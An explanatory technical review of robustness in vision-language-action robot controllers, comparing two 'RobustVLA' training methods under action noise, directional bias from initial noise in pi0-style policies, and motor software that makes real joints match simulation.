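A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It learns mainly from recorded demonstrations. Two teams have tested VLA models with altered actions, and both named their improved training method RobustVLA.

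Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, altered the movements after the network had produced them, in a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm called LIBERO. The table compares π₀, a widely used VLA model, before and after their training. The sizes are on a scale where the largest command is 1:

| Disturbance | Size | π₀ succeeds | With RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.0% | 95.5% |
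| Uniform noise | up to 0.04 either way | 63.5% | 69.8% |
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation 0.3 | 31.4% | 36.0% |
| Constant bias | 0.03 | 23.0% | 42.3% |
| Components replaced by extreme values | 5% chance | 52.7% | 58.7% |
| Sudden spikes | 5% chance, size 1 | 51.7% | 59.7% |

The constant bias did more harm than Gaussian noise ten times as large. Over 100 uncorrected steps, a bias of 0.03 adds up to 3, and Gaussian noise of 0.3 typically adds up to the same amount (0.3 × √100 = 3). The uniform noise, with a standard deviation of 0.023, typically adds up to only 0.23 over the same number of steps. In longer tasks, the bias does more damage than the Gaussian noise.

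Guo and colleagues find that VLA models are more sensitive to altered actions than to altered images, instructions or surroundings. They attribute this to errors taking the robot into situations missing from its demonstrations, where it makes further errors. In theory, the total error can grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length could quadruple the error.

For each demonstrated action, the team look for the change of up to 0.03 that the network handles worst, then train the network on both the original and the altered action. The method resembles Tessler and colleagues' adversary, but it learns from a fixed set of recordings, without trial and error. Average success over the five disturbances rose from 44 to 53 per cent. The largest gain, 19 percentage points, was under constant bias, whose size equals the largest change used in training.

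The team also tested on a real Fairino FR5 arm. They altered its motor calibration, interfered with its communication link, and disturbed its images, instructions and surroundings. After 25 demonstrations of one task, π₀ succeeded in 37.5 per cent of the disturbed trials and RobustVLA in 92.5 per cent. With 100 demonstrations, the figures were 65 and 95 per cent. These rates combine all the disturbances, so they do not show how much of the gain came from tolerating altered actions.

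Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, let the model practise in the simulator with noisy images and actions. They compared nine models on LIBERO under Gaussian action noise, including these five:

| Model | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 53.6% | 39.2% | 11.7% |
| π₀ | 77.5% | 42.5% | 18.4% |
| RIPT-VLA (practice without the new terms) | 84.7% | 48.1% | 18.8% |
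| OpenVLA-OFT (demonstrations only) | 87.4% | 52.3% | 20.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' RobustVLA | 88.5% | 53.1% | 22.7% |

Each figure is based on 2,000 runs, 50 for each of 40 tasks. RobustVLA's lead of four or five points over RIPT-VLA is too large to be due to chance, but its lead of one or two points over OpenVLA-OFT could be. No training method made much difference at the highest noise level.

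The two teams' figures for π₀ also disagree. With Gaussian noise at 0.3, Guo and colleagues measured 31.4 per cent and Zhang and colleagues 18.4 per cent. Guo and colleagues also report that π₀ fails completely at a noise level of 0.1, where Zhang and colleagues measured 77.5 per cent with Gaussian noise. The complete failure can't refer to Gaussian noise, because Guo and colleagues measured 31.4 per cent at the higher Gaussian level of 0.3. A noise level is therefore hard to interpret unless the type of noise is also stated.

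Zhang and colleagues also prove upper limits on how much reward a robot can lose to noise, but these limits are too loose to certify a robot because they contain a factor Lᴴ. Here H is the number of steps and L is the most by which one step can magnify a small difference in position. With L = 1.05 and 200 steps, the factor is about 17,000. The proof also assumes that the reward changes gradually with the robot's state, whereas the reward in the experiments jumps from 0 to 1 when the task succeeds. The team used the theorems to choose its training terms and measured the success rates under particular kinds of noise.

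A success rate can also hide changes in how the robot moves. *Is Success All You Need* (2026) finds that VLA models can complete a task under disturbed inputs while following a substantially different path. The study did not alter actions, but doing so could cause the same problem. For example, a robot that swings its arm 20 centimetres wider but still delivers the cup counts as a success, even if a person could have been standing in the way.

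### Random numbers inside the controller

Many VLA models also choose their movements partly at random. π₀ starts from a table of random numbers, one for each component of the movement at each of the next several steps, and its network gradually turns this table into a planned movement. Two runs from the same image can therefore produce different commands.

*ε̃: Does Initial Noise Induce Directional Bias in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows that these random numbers push the whole movement in a particular direction. They come from a distribution with mean zero, but their average over a short plan is rarely exactly zero. Over 16 steps, it typically differs from zero by 0.25. Lee and colleagues tested 64 tables of random numbers on 120 combinations of scene and instruction, and compared the direction of each table's average with the direction of the shift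 in movement. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the agreement was 0.98 for π₀, 0.96 for its successor π₀.₅ and 0.87 for GR00T N1.7.

The simplest correction is to subtract the average from the random numbers before the network uses them. This raised π₀.₅'s success rate on LIBERO from 93.8 to 96.7 per cent without any retraining. Also training the model to give the same answer when every random number changes sign raised success to 98.6 per cent. Starting from zeros, which removes the randomness, gave 95.7 per cent, also better than the original random policy.

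In five trials of each of ten tasks on a real xArm6 arm, the full correction raised π₀.₅'s success rate from 40 per cent (20 of 50 trials, 95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 55 per cent) to 68 per cent (34 of 50 trials, 53 to 80 per cent). The uncorrected model often pressed down on objects until the robot stopped, which never happened with the full correction. Tasks that involved hanging an object did not improve.

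This variation is in the commanded action, so better motors would not reduce it. It is a probabilistic choice, like a swarm robot's decision to leave the nest, but an engineer cannot read the probability of a particular movement from the code. To estimate the transition probabilities, the engineer has to run the controller many times from the same situation.

### Making real motors match the simulator

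Motor errors can also be reduced before the learned controller has to deal with them. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, add software to each motor that makes the joint move as the simulator assumes. Their simulator treats a joint like a damped spring that pulls towards a target angle:

inertia × acceleration = K × (target − angle) − D × speed,

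plus any outside force, where K is the stiffness of the spring and D is the damping.

The motor software runs 500 times a second and has three parts. The first calculates the torque a standard motor would need to follow this equation. The second corrects any difference between the joint's measured angle and the angle the equation predicts. The third, a disturbance observer, compares the commanded torque with the measured motion, treats the difference as friction or load, and cancels it.

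If the real motor's response differs from the standard one by a fraction Δ, feedback of strength G reduces the effect to about Δ/(1 + G). A motor that responds 30 per cent too strongly causes an error of 1 per cent when G is 29. More of the error remains in fast motions, because feedback is weaker for them.

Yamamori and colleagues measured how far real hardware strayed from the simulated motion, first with a single joint and then with a seven-joint arm tracing a figure of eight:

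| Motor software | Single joint, mean error | Tip of the arm, mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Factory controller | 2.8° | 37 mm |
| Simple feedback, tuned by hand | 1.9° | 4.7 mm |
| New method without the observer | 0.15° | 2.6 mm |
| New method with the observer | 0.10° | 1.3 mm |

The arm's policy was trained only in simulation. Much of the improvement came from replacing the factory controller with simple feedback, and the new method then reduced the remaining error by 72 per cent. These results are averages over five runs, but a bound on the simulation gap would need the largest error over many varied trials.

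The team also ran the software on a robot with wheeled legs, which climbed a slope, and on a humanoid, which walked forward, but they give no success rates for either. The humanoid's training also varied friction, stiffness and damping, so its policy may have tolerated some motor error without the new software.

The method does not guarantee a limit on the remaining error. It works only while the motor has enough torque and speed to follow the simulated motion. It also treats each joint's inertia as constant, which is reasonable for the team's highly geared motors but not for motors with little gearing.

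Motor software can correct only the errors that its sensors detect. It can remove a steady error caused by a load, because the angle sensor shows that the joint has sagged. But if the sensor's zero point has shifted by two degrees, the software moves the joint to an angle that is two degrees off. The result is a constant bias, the kind of altered action that lowered π₀'s success rate most in Guo and colleagues' tests. A joint sensor also can't detect that a wheel has slipped or that the gripper has dropped a cup, so the learned controller still has to cope with those errors.
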